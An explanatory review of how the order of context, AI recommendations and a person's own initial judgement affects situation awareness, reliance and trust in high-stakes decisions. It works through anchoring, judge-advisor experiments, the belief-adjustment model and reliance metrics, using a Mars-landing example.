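# Showing context before an AI recommendation: effects on situation awareness, reliance and trust in high-stakes decisions

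## Decisions made with an AI recommender: the steps and the terms

An AI recommender is a computer system that proposes an answer or a course of action to a person who makes the final decision. For example, it may suggest a diagnosis to a radiologist or an airport to a pilot. The user may also see context, meaning facts about the case or its surroundings that bear on the decision, such as the patient's history or the weather at the airport. Context differs from an explanation, which gives reasons for the system's output. Designers must decide whether and when to show context, and whether the user must give an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Researchers study how these choices affect the user's grasp of the situation, final decision and trust in the system.

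In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), volunteers played a commander orbiting Mars who must execute or abort a probe's landing. The commander first takes in the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms, and the angle at which the probe has to enter the atmosphere. Next, the commander judges how these facts affect the landing. For example, a storm far from the landing site may not matter, while one directly above it could end the mission. A mission computer then recommends executing or aborting a proposed trajectory, and the commander makes the final decision.

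Srivastava and colleagues describe decisions made with an AI recommender using the OODA loop, a widely used model with four stages: collecting data (observation), turning the data into a picture of the situation (orientation), choosing a course of action (decision) and carrying it out (action). A recommender usually takes over the first two stages and often part of the third. It collects the data, generates possible solutions and recommends one. The person joins at the decision stage, with a proposal already on the screen, and may not have observed or judged anything beforehand. Srivastava and colleagues describe the person's remaining role as mainly that of a "safety checkpoint". Their journal article, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, calls this arrangement AI-advised decision making.

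Airline training also helps show which steps drop out. Many airlines teach pilots the sequence FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then, after a pause to reflect marked by the dash, decision, execution and check. If an engine fails and a tool responds with a ranked list of airports, the pilot can skip the first three steps and start at the decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that tools built this way support only the very end of a decision. They say such tools push pilots to reason backward, from a proposed result to the facts that might justify it, instead of forward from the facts to a result. A pilot who reasons backward can confirm that nothing rules out the first airport on the list without ever considering which other airports would be suitable.

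People can still go back to the facts after seeing a recommendation if the facts are available and there is time to read them. People who skip the early steps in that case do so out of habit or haste. When a system shows only the recommendation, nobody can carry out those steps.

### What a human check needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual hopes behind keeping a person in the decision: that people will consider ethics and social norms, that they will judge unusual cases better than a machine does, and that person and machine together will decide better than either alone. The paper treats reducing risk as the main purpose and derives from it four conditions that an overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power, such as a working stop button, self-control, including the ability to keep their attention on the task,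 and fitting intentions. They also need epistemic access, defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This knowledge need not be perfect, but the overseer must know enough to recognise that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it.

That knowledge covers both the AI system and the case being decided. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the same four conditions, counts the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences as parts of the decision situation. A commander might know the mission computer's track record well and still be unaware that a storm has moved over the landing site this morning. Context supplies knowledge of the case, whereas training, confidence scores and explanations mostly supply knowledge of the system.

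A track record cannot replace knowledge of the case. Suppose the mission computer gives the right verdict in 90 landings out of 100, and the commander sees only the verdicts. Approving all of them yields 90 right decisions and lets all ten errors through. If the commander instead rejects ten verdicts chosen blindly, on average nine rejections will overturn a correct verdict and one will catch an error, so the number of right decisions falls to 82. A commander who fears a crash more than a lost landing might reasonably abort more often, but the extra aborts would still fall on right and wrong verdicts alike. To do better, the commander needs evidence that tends to differ between the landings where the computer is right and those where it is wrong, and the obvious place to find it is in the facts of the case.

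The argument establishes that a check needs such evidence, but not that people will use the evidence well, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Sterz and colleagues report the criticism that researchers have little proof that combining human and machine abilities reliably leads to better decisions than either would make alone. They also note the irony that developers often build AI systems to improve on human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

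Knowing more is also of limited use to people who cannot influence the decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment that ended in a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results reflect participants' own impressions, not a test of what they knew, but they suggest that adding context will do little when the only practical option is "approve".

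### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers call a person's working knowledge of a case situation awareness. The standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides it into three levels:

- Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment", within some span of time and space. The pilot sees that the crosswind at the nearest airport is 16 knots.
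- Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning". In normal flight 16 knots may be no great concern, but the pilot has lost an engine and understands that it might now be critical.
- Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The pilot expects the wind to rise before the aircraft can get there.

The levels matter when designing a context display, because a screen full of readings supports level 1 at most. The crosswind example comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose tool highlighted such a value once the pilot had selected an engine failure, which helps with level 2. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, from several fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count shows that the link is found often, but not how strong it is or whether a particular display would improve situation awareness or performance.

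Shared situation awareness extends the idea to a team. It is the overlap in how the members understand the situation, as far as their tasks require it. For present purposes, the commander and the mission computer have it if both place the storm over the landing site. They do not need to share everything, and the commander can do without most of the numbers behind the trajectory. The computer's "awareness" means only the state of the world as its data and model represent it. The National Academies expect mismatches to be common, since people and AI systems draw on different sensors and inputs and interpret them through different models.

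More overlap is not always better. If the computer uses an old storm map and the commander has just looked at a new image, the human check is meant to catch the disagreement between them. Agreement between a person and a recommender counts as success only when the recommender is right, and this applies to every experiment that uses agreement as its measure.

### Automation bias, reliance and trust

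Two common definitions of automation bias describe slightly different failures. Sterz and colleagues quote an older one, in which people use an automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In this case, the commander reads "execute" and never opens the storm map. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In this case, the commander opens the map and sees the storm, but assumes the recommendation already accounts for it. Showing people context before the recommendation directly addresses the first failure but may do much less for the second.

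According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on older, non-AI automation found that users overlooked problems the automation failed to flag and acted on its advice when it was wrong. There is evidence that people make these errors with AI too, including in medical diagnosis, though the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Proposed explanations are that people miss signs of an error, believe the machine's judgement is better than their own, and prefer mental shortcuts.

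The European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations, according to the European Commission's page on the Act's human oversight article, *Article 14*. After the 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

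Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when the computer recommends "execute", the storm makes a landing unsafe, and the commander executes. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, as when the computer recommends "execute" on a clear day and the commander aborts. Zhang and colleagues call both inappropriate reliance and say it is why, in laboratory studies, a person and an AI system together often do worse than one of them alone.

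Overreliance is an outcome, which a researcher scores against the correct answer, while automation bias is a way of arriving at a decision. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and the wording of the AI Act comes close to doing so. A commander who studies the storm map carefully but misreads it just as the computer did has overrelied without any automation bias. Another who approves every verdict without reading it shows automation bias, but has not overrelied if all the verdicts happen to be right. An experiment with a recommender that never errs therefore cannot measure overreliance, however careless its participants are.

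Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. The glossary of the National Academies volume defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It adds that trust can mediate how far people rely on a technology. Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. A commander with thirty seconds left and no other source of information may follow a computer that they distrust, and one who thinks highly of the computer may overrule it because of what they have seen on the map. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is, either overall or from case to case. Even a commander whose trust is perfectly calibrated may be unable to act on it when they have no time or other information.

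### Three questions about order

Writers on this subject use "order" for three separate design choices.

Decisions made with an AI recommender can differ in three ways. The first is whether the person sees context at all, which affects how much information they have. The second is whether the context comes before or after the recommendation. The information is the same either way, but the order changes which part the person has in mind when they see the rest. A value seen early can pull a later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The third is whether the person must record their own judgement before the recommendation appears. Doing so makes them reach a view, but they may then be reluctant to give up the position they have stated, whether or not it is right.

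The table combines the three choices, using the Mars landing as the example. "Context first" is the middle row, and "recommendation first" and "judgement first" are the columns, so context first can be combined with either.

| | Recommendation first: no judgement required beforehand | Judgement first: the person records a judgement, then sees the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **No context** | The commander sees "execute" and approves or rejects it. | The commander judges the trajectory from its own charts, sees the computer's verdict, and decides. |
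| **Context first** | The commander reads the satellite, storm and entry-angle screens, sees the verdict, and decides. | The commander reads the screens, records "execute" or "abort", sees the verdict, and decides again. |
| **Context after the recommendation** | The commander sees the verdict, reads the screens, and decides. | The commander judges from the charts, sees the verdict, reads the screens, and decides. |

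Many real displays show the context and the recommendation together on one screen. Users can then look at either first, so the designer cannot be sure that they saw the context before the recommendation. There is a similar uncertainty in the left-hand cell of the middle row. People who have read the context may well form a view before the recommendation arrives, but without a record neither the designer nor a researcher can tell whether they did.

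*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the left column "AI-first" and the right column "human-first". If everyone in a comparison of those two workflows sees the same case materials, the result is evidence about the effect of recording a judgement first and tells us little about context. The Mars experiment has the opposite limitation. Everyone in it recorded a decision before seeing the computer's verdict on the trajectory, and Srivastava and colleagues varied whether participants had context beforehand, so they were comparing the top and middle cells of the right column. Their results can show what context adds for people who also record a decision first, but not whether the same facts would have helped as much after the recommendation.

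## How the order of information can change a judgement

According to the rules of probability, a commander should reach the same belief about the landing whether the storm map or the computer's verdict comes first, because updating on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order. In practice, the order often affects what people believe. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, some in which earlier information has more influence and others in which later information does. The finding that order matters therefore does not by itself justify showing the facts first.

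### Anchoring on an early value

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives a simple demonstration of anchoring in which a speaker asks half an audience whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 45 when he died, and asks the other half the same about 75. Everyone then estimates his age at death. Those who heard 45 tend to give lower ages than those who heard 75. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this process as anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a value they have already considered and move away from it, but usually not far enough.

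A doctor who would have prescribed 20 mg might settle on 30 mg after seeing a recommended dose of 40 mg before thinking about the patient. Context can act as an anchor too. If the patient's notes give last month's dose as 10 mg, a doctor who reads them first may start from that dose.

Researchers disagree about why people's estimates stay too close to an anchor. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, attribute at least part of the effect to a wish to avoid extreme adjustments. Across seven studies with 5,279 participants, plainly irrelevant cues changed how far people adjusted. In six of the studies, participants were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when it was closer to the largest adjustment allowed. If the same thing happens with software, the range of the slider a doctor uses to edit a recommended dose could affect the dose chosen.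 *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes the idea that people adjust from an anchor and stop too soon, and reports no evidence that they adjust in a single direction. Advising people to adjust further makes sense only if they are adjusting in the first place.

Two differences complicate applying anchoring experiments to recommenders. First, the number 45 in the Elvis example contains no information about Elvis, whereas a recommendation usually contains information about the case. A commander whose computer is right nine times out of ten should move towards its recommendation, and only movement beyond what its reliability justifies is bias. Researchers can isolate that excess by giving people advice with no value, and *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017) treats people's failure to ignore such advice as evidence for anchoring. Second, anchoring tasks typically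 ask for a number. A recommendation to "execute" is not a number, so any anchoring on it has to work through the commander's sense of how likely a safe landing is.

### Reading the facts once an answer is known

An early recommendation may also lead people to look at fewer of the facts that follow, as in automation bias, or to look at all of them but interpret them differently. A storm on the edge of the landing site could seem a serious threat to a commander with no view yet, but a tolerable nuisance to one who knows that the computer favours landing. Showing more facts will not help in that case, because the commander has already seen the storm and misjudged how much it matters.

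Both effects are reasons to show context before the recommendation. A person who reads the storm map first has no answer in mind that could make them stop reading early or bias how they interpret the map. The benefit should be largest where the facts are ambiguous, as with a faint shadow on an X-ray, and smaller where they leave little room for interpretation, as with an empty fuel tank.

Research on human advice suggests that seeing an answer early does not always narrow people's search for information. In one of the five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who received advice before forming an opinion were more likely to look for additional cues than people who had judged first. *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (Tzioti) reviews earlier work suggesting that advice can remind people of information they had failed to recall and raise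 options they had not considered. The literature review in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes a study that made advice available at different stages and found that it affected people's research less than their subsequent judgements.

The effect plausibly depends on what people think the advice is for. They will look for more facts if they treat it as a claim to check, and fewer if they treat it as a way to save effort. A pilot with ten minutes of fuel left and a ranked list of airports has good reason to look for fewer.

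### Holding to a recorded judgement

Once people have an opinion of their own, they tend to keep most of it. Much of the evidence comes from a research design called the judge-advisor system. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced this design, in which one participant, the judge, is responsible for the decision and one or more advisers offer opinions. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the usual sequence, in which the judge forms an opinion unaided, receives the advice and then gives a final answer.

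Judges in these experiments give their own opinions more weight than accuracy warrants. According to Tzioti, they move on average about 25% of the way towards the advice, so a judge who guesses 40 and hears 60 typically ends near 45. Treffenstädt reports that both experts and novices do this, and that feedback on performance does not eliminate it. Judges have also discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even after seeing the outcomes. Of these findings, this last one is probably the closest to the situation of a person using an AI recommender.

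The three common explanations for why people discount advice are that they can inspect the reasons behind their own opinion but not the adviser's, that they wrongly believe their own opinion is better, and that their first estimate acts as an anchor. Treffenstädt reports that studies able to compare these explanations have found less support for anchoring than for the other two. If missing reasons are the main cause, showing why the recommender reached its answer should reduce the discounting. People's inflated view of their own ability would be harder to address through design.

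These explanations apply even if the judge writes nothing down. A commander who has silently concluded "abort" has the same reasons, and the same confidence in them, as one who has pressed the button. Recording the answer could also make the judge reluctant to contradict it, but researchers cannot measure this effect separately with the usual sequence, because every judge in it both forms an opinion and states it.

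If people make their own judgement before seeing a recommendation, their commitment to that judgement should reduce the recommendation's influence, whether it is right or wrong. They would then follow fewer bad recommendations but also reject more good ones. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often the recommender is wrong, how much harm each kind of error does, and how good the person's unaided judgement was.

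People who commit to a judgement first can still be misled by a wrong recommendation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used the judge-advisor sequence with 348 online participants, who made predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend, saw the predictions of one or more AI systems, and then predicted again. Strong agreement within a panel of AIs led to overreliance, even though every participant had already recorded a prediction.

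Thinking first can also affect the advice itself. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought a decision through on their own are more likely to mention their preliminary conclusion when they ask for advice, which can anchor the adviser. The commander can't anchor the mission computer this way, because it calculates its verdict without input from the commander. A doctor may anchor a conversational system by typing in a suspected diagnosis and asking whether it agrees.

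### Recency and the belief-adjustment model

Recency is the extra weight that people give to whatever they saw last. Its opposite, an advantage for what came first, is called primacy. The best-known attempt to predict when each will occur is the belief-adjustment model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1, which the person revises as each piece of evidence arrives:

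Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after the k-th piece of evidence, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before it, which serves as the anchor. The term s(xₖ) is the value the person gives to the new evidence, R is the reference point they compare it with, and wₖ, also between 0 and 1, is how strongly they react.

The reference point, R, depends on the task. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, R is zero and the value of each piece of evidence ranges from −1 to +1. When each piece of evidence suggests its own level of belief, R is the current belief and the formula becomes a running average.

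How strongly a person reacts to new evidence also depends on their current belief, Sₖ₋₁. The weight is α × Sₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in favour, where α and β describe how sensitive the person is to each kind. The stronger the current belief, the more evidence against the claim lowers it and the less evidence in favour raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

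For example, a commander might start with a belief of 0.5 in the claim that the landing is safe, with α and β both equal to 1. The storm counts against the claim with a strength of 0.4, and the computer's "execute" recommendation counts for it with a strength of 0.6.

- Storm first: the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.30, then rises to 0.72 when the verdict arrives.
- Verdict first: the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.80, then falls to 0.48 when the commander sees the storm.

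The same two facts, in opposite orders, leave one commander fairly confident and the other undecided. Multiplying out the two sequences shows that the gap between their final beliefs equals αβ times the product of the two strengths, here 0.24, whatever the starting belief.

If both items are favourable, their order does not affect the final belief. Each item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, so strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.88 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata likewise summarise the predictions as strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. When a person checks an AI recommendation, the order should therefore matter most if the context and the recommendation conflict, which includes the cases where the check might catch an error.

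These predictions apply to step-by-step judgements, in which people state a belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn also considered end-of-sequence judgements, in which people see every item and answer once. In their model, people given a short series of simple items form a first impression, often from the earliest item, and adjust it once for the combined effect of the rest, so early evidence has more influence. If the items are complex, people cannot hold them all in mind, so they revise their belief as they go along without being asked, which again produces recency. In very long series, people become less responsive to new items, which shifts the result back towards primacy.

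Asking the person for a judgement before showing the AI recommendation makes the task step-by-step, because they have to state a belief before the last item arrives. On this model, the recommendation should gain influence because it comes last. The findings on discounted advice suggest that it loses influence instead, because the person now has an opinion to defend. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a given task.

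The recency prediction has held up in tests with mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency in comparisons both between people and within the same people. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the formula implies, and it remained significant after training intended to help participants understand the task. A warning about order would therefore probably not be enough for users of a recommender. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who update their beliefs about a company's accounts as evidence comes in.

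### A simplified averaging case

A simplified running average makes the mechanisms easier to compare. Suppose the weight is always 0.5, so each new item moves the belief halfway towards the value it suggests. The commander initially puts the chance of a safe landing at 0.5. The context, correctly read, suggests 0.2, and the recommendation suggests 0.9. The first two rows of the table show this case in both orders, and each of the other three rows changes one assumption.

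| Arrangement | After the first item | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Context, then recommendation | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Recommendation, then context read as 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Recommendation, then context read as 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Recommendation, and the commander never reads the context | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Context, recorded judgement, then recommendation with a weight of 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

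Recency is the only order effect in the top two rows. The last item counts for half of the final belief, and the first item and the starting point count for a quarter each. The commander's final belief is 0.625 when the context comes first and 0.45 when the recommendation comes first. A designer who puts the context first to weaken the recommendation therefore strengthens it.

In the third row, the commander has already seen "execute" and takes the storm to be milder than it is, reading the evidence as 0.6 when it should be 0.2. With the recommendation first, the commander's final belief is now 0.65, slightly higher than with context first. The distortion has to be fairly large to reverse the ranking, because the commander must read the context as above 0.55. Skimming the context can also reverse the ranking, but if the commander still reads the storm correctly, the weight on the context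 must fall from 0.5 to below 0.15.

In the bottom row, the commander records 0.35 and then moves only a quarter of the way to the recommendation, as judges in advice experiments do on average. The final belief is 0.49, which is lower than the top row's 0.625 entirely because the commander gives the recommendation less weight.

Showing context first protects a judgement if an early recommendation would have distorted or cut short the reading of the facts, or if the person commits to a view before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise, recency works against it, because the recommendation comes last and gets more weight. A low final belief is an advantage only when the computer is wrong. If the storm had been harmless and the landing safe, the commander who ended at 0.625 would have been nearer the truth than the one who ended at 0.49.

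The calculation treats the context and the recommendation as separate evidence, which they often are not. *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) distinguishes facts that a model used to compute its advice from facts known only to the person. It recommends a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which people leave the model to process the facts it already has. If the mission computer has already accounted for the storm, a commander who also rates the landing lower because of the storm counts it twice. By that reasoning, the most useful context to show is the facts the model does not have. But the strategy assumes that the model has processed its inputs correctly, so a commander whose job includes catching processing errors also needs to see some of the facts the computer used.

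### Experiments that varied when human advice arrives

Sniezek and Buckley compared "cued" judges, who saw their advisers' answers before forming an opinion, with "independent" judges, who chose an answer first. For AI recommenders, these orders are called recommendation first and judgement first. The advisers were real participants, but according to Treffenstädt they could only give their advice and could not respond to what the judge did with it. Someone using a recommender that shows only a verdict is in much the same position as those judges.

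Twenty years later Rader and colleagues returned to the comparison with a numerical task, guessing a person's age from a photograph. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one online experiment in which 605 participants could earn a small bonus by guessing within three years of the correct age. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. The other half saw the photograph, made a guess, received the advice and could then revise their guess. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible.

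Participants who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than those who had guessed first, contrary to what simple anchoring would suggest. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect. The participants started from the advice, then found reasons to go a little higher or lower. They also had less confidence in the advice than the other group did, and the analysis linked this to the push-away effect. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used a median value in classic anchoring tasks, so the effect is not limited to advice.

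Those who had guessed first felt confident and followed the advice when it was close to their guess, and tended to ignore it when the two were far apart. However, agreement is only a rough test of the advice's quality, because a person and an adviser who make the same mistake will also agree, and the person will become more confident in a wrong answer.

Another experiment, with 1,232 participants, measured accuracy and included bad advice. Some groups received extreme estimates, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. The advice-first participants anchored on these numbers even when they were very improbable, which made them less accurate. Good advice also helped them less than it could have, because they adjusted their estimates away from it. Participants who guessed first were more accurate overall. According to the Association for Psychological Science, both orders produced better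 estimates than no advice.

These results explain how early advice can influence people too much and too little in the same task. People who adjust a sensible number by a few years move away from a good answer, while the same adjustment to an absurd number still leaves them far from one. If a recommender is usually right but occasionally very wrong, this supports having people make their own judgement before they see its recommendation, because they are there to stop the rare bad one.

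The experiments do not show which part of the arrangement made the difference. Advice-first participants saw the advice, then the photograph, then gave one estimate. The others saw the photograph, gave an estimate, then saw the advice and could answer again. The groups therefore differed in when they saw the photograph, whether they recorded an estimate before the advice, and how many estimates they could give. To separate these effects, a researcher would need another group that saw the photograph and then the advice without giving an estimate in between, which would test context first with no initial judgement required.

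Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) reported a result that seems to contradict the case for judging first. In three studies, participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in various foods. Some could form their own estimates before receiving the opinions, and others, in a "blindfold" condition, could not. The blindfolded participants were more accurate in all three. The researchers suggest that having an opinion of one's own interferes with using other people's well.

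The two findings are compatible if people's own estimates are more useful in some tasks than in others. Most people have a lifetime of practice at judging ages from faces but very little at judging calories, so an independent guess adds useful information about age and mostly noise about calories. The blindfold arrangement also has a drawback for high-stakes decisions that average accuracy does not show. People who know nothing about the case can combine several opinions sensibly, but they have nothing to compare a single recommendation with if it is wrong.

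All of these experiments on timing used human advice, or advice that participants believed to be human, and people may respond differently to a machine. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites evidence that people shift their judgements less towards information labelled as statistical than towards the same information labelled as human. If that holds for AI recommenders, an early recommendation may influence people less than early human advice does, and people who have already recorded a judgement may discount a later one even more.

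## How situation awareness, reliance and trust are measured

Researchers need separate measures of situation awareness (what people know about the case), reliance (what they do with the recommendation) and trust (what they think of the system), because showing context first might change one without changing the others. For example, a commander might understand a landing better, or trust the computer more, and still make the same decision. The decision might also change without the commander understanding the landing any better.

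### Situation awareness: questions, ratings and agreement

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s. The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that instant. In the Mars task, the experimenter might ask where the storm is (level 1), whether it threatens the landing (level 2) and where it will be when the probe enters the atmosphere (level 3). The simulator records the true state, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong and report the percentage correct at each level.

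SAGAT needs a task that researchers can pause, which rules out most real clinics and cockpits. It also tests memory, because the screens are blank while participants answer. A commander who knows where to look up the wind speed but doesn't remember it scores lower. A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the answers, on the assumption that people who understand the situation will find the answer faster.

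In a study of presentation order, what a situation awareness score measures depends on when the experimenter pauses the task to ask questions. A pause just before the recommendation measures what the person has learned from the context alone. A later pause also captures any change in how they interpret the facts after seeing the recommendation. To compare people who see the context before the recommendation with people who see it after, the experimenter has to pause just before the final decision, the first point at which both groups have had the same information.

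The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves, usually after the task. The full version has ten seven-point scales in three groups: the demands on the person's attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S) and their understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

People can complete SART in a few minutes after real work, but they cannot report what they do not know, so a commander who never noticed the storm may rate their own understanding highly. The formula also mixes knowledge with workload. In a short version with one rating per group, a commander who gives 6 for understanding and 4 for supply scores 7 if they rate demand at 3 but only 4 if they rate it at 6, even if their knowledge of the landing is the same. Comparisons of the two techniques have tended to find little or no correlation between their scores.

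Some studies, including the Mars experiments, instead infer shared situation awareness from how often the person agrees with the system. Agreement is easy to record but has several possible causes. A commander whose assessment of the storm matches the computer's will agree with it, but so will one who approves everything without looking. When there are only two possible answers, even a person who guesses will agree about half the time.

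### Formulas for reliance

Each case can produce an initial judgement, a recommendation and a final decision. Most measures of reliance compare these with one another or with the correct answer.

| Measure | Formula | Needs an initial judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions | No |
| Accuracy when the recommender is right | Correct final decisions in these cases ÷ all cases with a right recommendation | No |
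| Accuracy when the recommender is wrong | Correct final decisions in these cases ÷ all cases with a wrong recommendation | No |
| Switching rate | Initial disagreements in which the person adopts the recommendation ÷ all initial disagreements | Yes |
| Weight of advice | (Final answer − initial answer) ÷ (recommended answer − initial answer) | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong initial judgements changed to match a right recommendation ÷ all cases with a wrong initial judgement and a right recommendation | Yes |
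| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right initial judgements kept despite a wrong recommendation ÷ all cases with a right initial judgement and a wrong recommendation | Yes |

The agreement rate does not account for whether the recommendation was right. For example, suppose a recommender gives ten yes-or-no answers, six of them right. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one.

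| | Right answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Second operator | 3 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 100% | 60% |

Both operators agree with the recommender 60% of the time, which is also how often it is right. A researcher who took this match as evidence of calibrated trust would rate them equally, although the first makes no mistakes and the second would have done better by accepting everything. Accepting six recommendations at random would give 52% accuracy on average. A match between agreement and reliability shows that a person accepts about the right number of recommendations, but not whether those recommendations are correct.

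Calculating accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations shows the difference. The first operator scores 100% in both sets of cases, while the second scores 50% when the recommender is right and 25% when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no task, subtracting these figures from 100% gives the underreliance and overreliance rates, respectively. With three or more possible answers, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer, so researchers have to count acceptances separately.

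Weight of advice suits numerical answers. For the typical judge described earlier, who guesses 40, hears 60 and ends near 45, it is about 0.25. It is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Like the switching rate, it measures how much the advice influenced the judge but not whether that influence was deserved.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which use only cases in which either the person's initial judgement or the recommendation was right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the two match, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own opinion. The ideal score is 1 on both. Someone who never changes an answer scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, so researchers need to report the two together.

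Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 laypeople to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, then showed them an AI's diagnosis and let them revise their answer. Everyone worked with two AIs, one trained on balanced data and one on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right in 30 out of 60. With the balanced AI, average relative AI reliance was 0.55 and average relative self-reliance was 0.58. With the unbalanced AI, they were 0.12 and 0.75.

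Participants had become less willing to change any answer. Taken alone, the rise in self-reliance could be misread as a sign that they had become better at resisting errors. On these averages, they gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where the unbalanced AI was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right.

Keeping both AIs at 50% accuracy gave each measure plenty of cases. Real recommenders are usually more accurate. If a recommender is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person alone would be right in 70, with mistakes unrelated to the recommender's, relative AI reliance is measured on about 27 cases and relative self-reliance on only 7. Experimenters can add errors to get more cases, but this may change how participants treat the recommender.

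Studies define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as overreliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who count it only if the person's own answer was right before they saw the recommendation. If someone starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after the AI recommends the same one, that is overreliance under the first definition but not the second.

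The remaining two studies took a "dominance" view and assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The review itself uses another formula for overreliance, dividing the number of right answers that people abandoned by the number of all initial disagreements, including those in which the recommender was right. With that denominator, the same behaviour produces a lower overreliance rate when the recommender is more accurate. Readers cannot compare overreliance percentages from two experiments without checking the denominators.

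### Telling good advice from bad, or accepting less of it

A person who follows fewer wrong recommendations may have learned to recognise them, or may have started rejecting more recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities by measuring both sensitivity, which is how well a person tells a signal from noise, and response bias, which is their general tendency to say "yes".

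*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to recommendations. The signal is a right recommendation, and saying "yes" means accepting it. The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations the person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong ones they accept. The usual formulas are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the person accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. The criterion, c, measures response bias. It is negative when the person tends to accept recommendations and positive when they tend to reject them.

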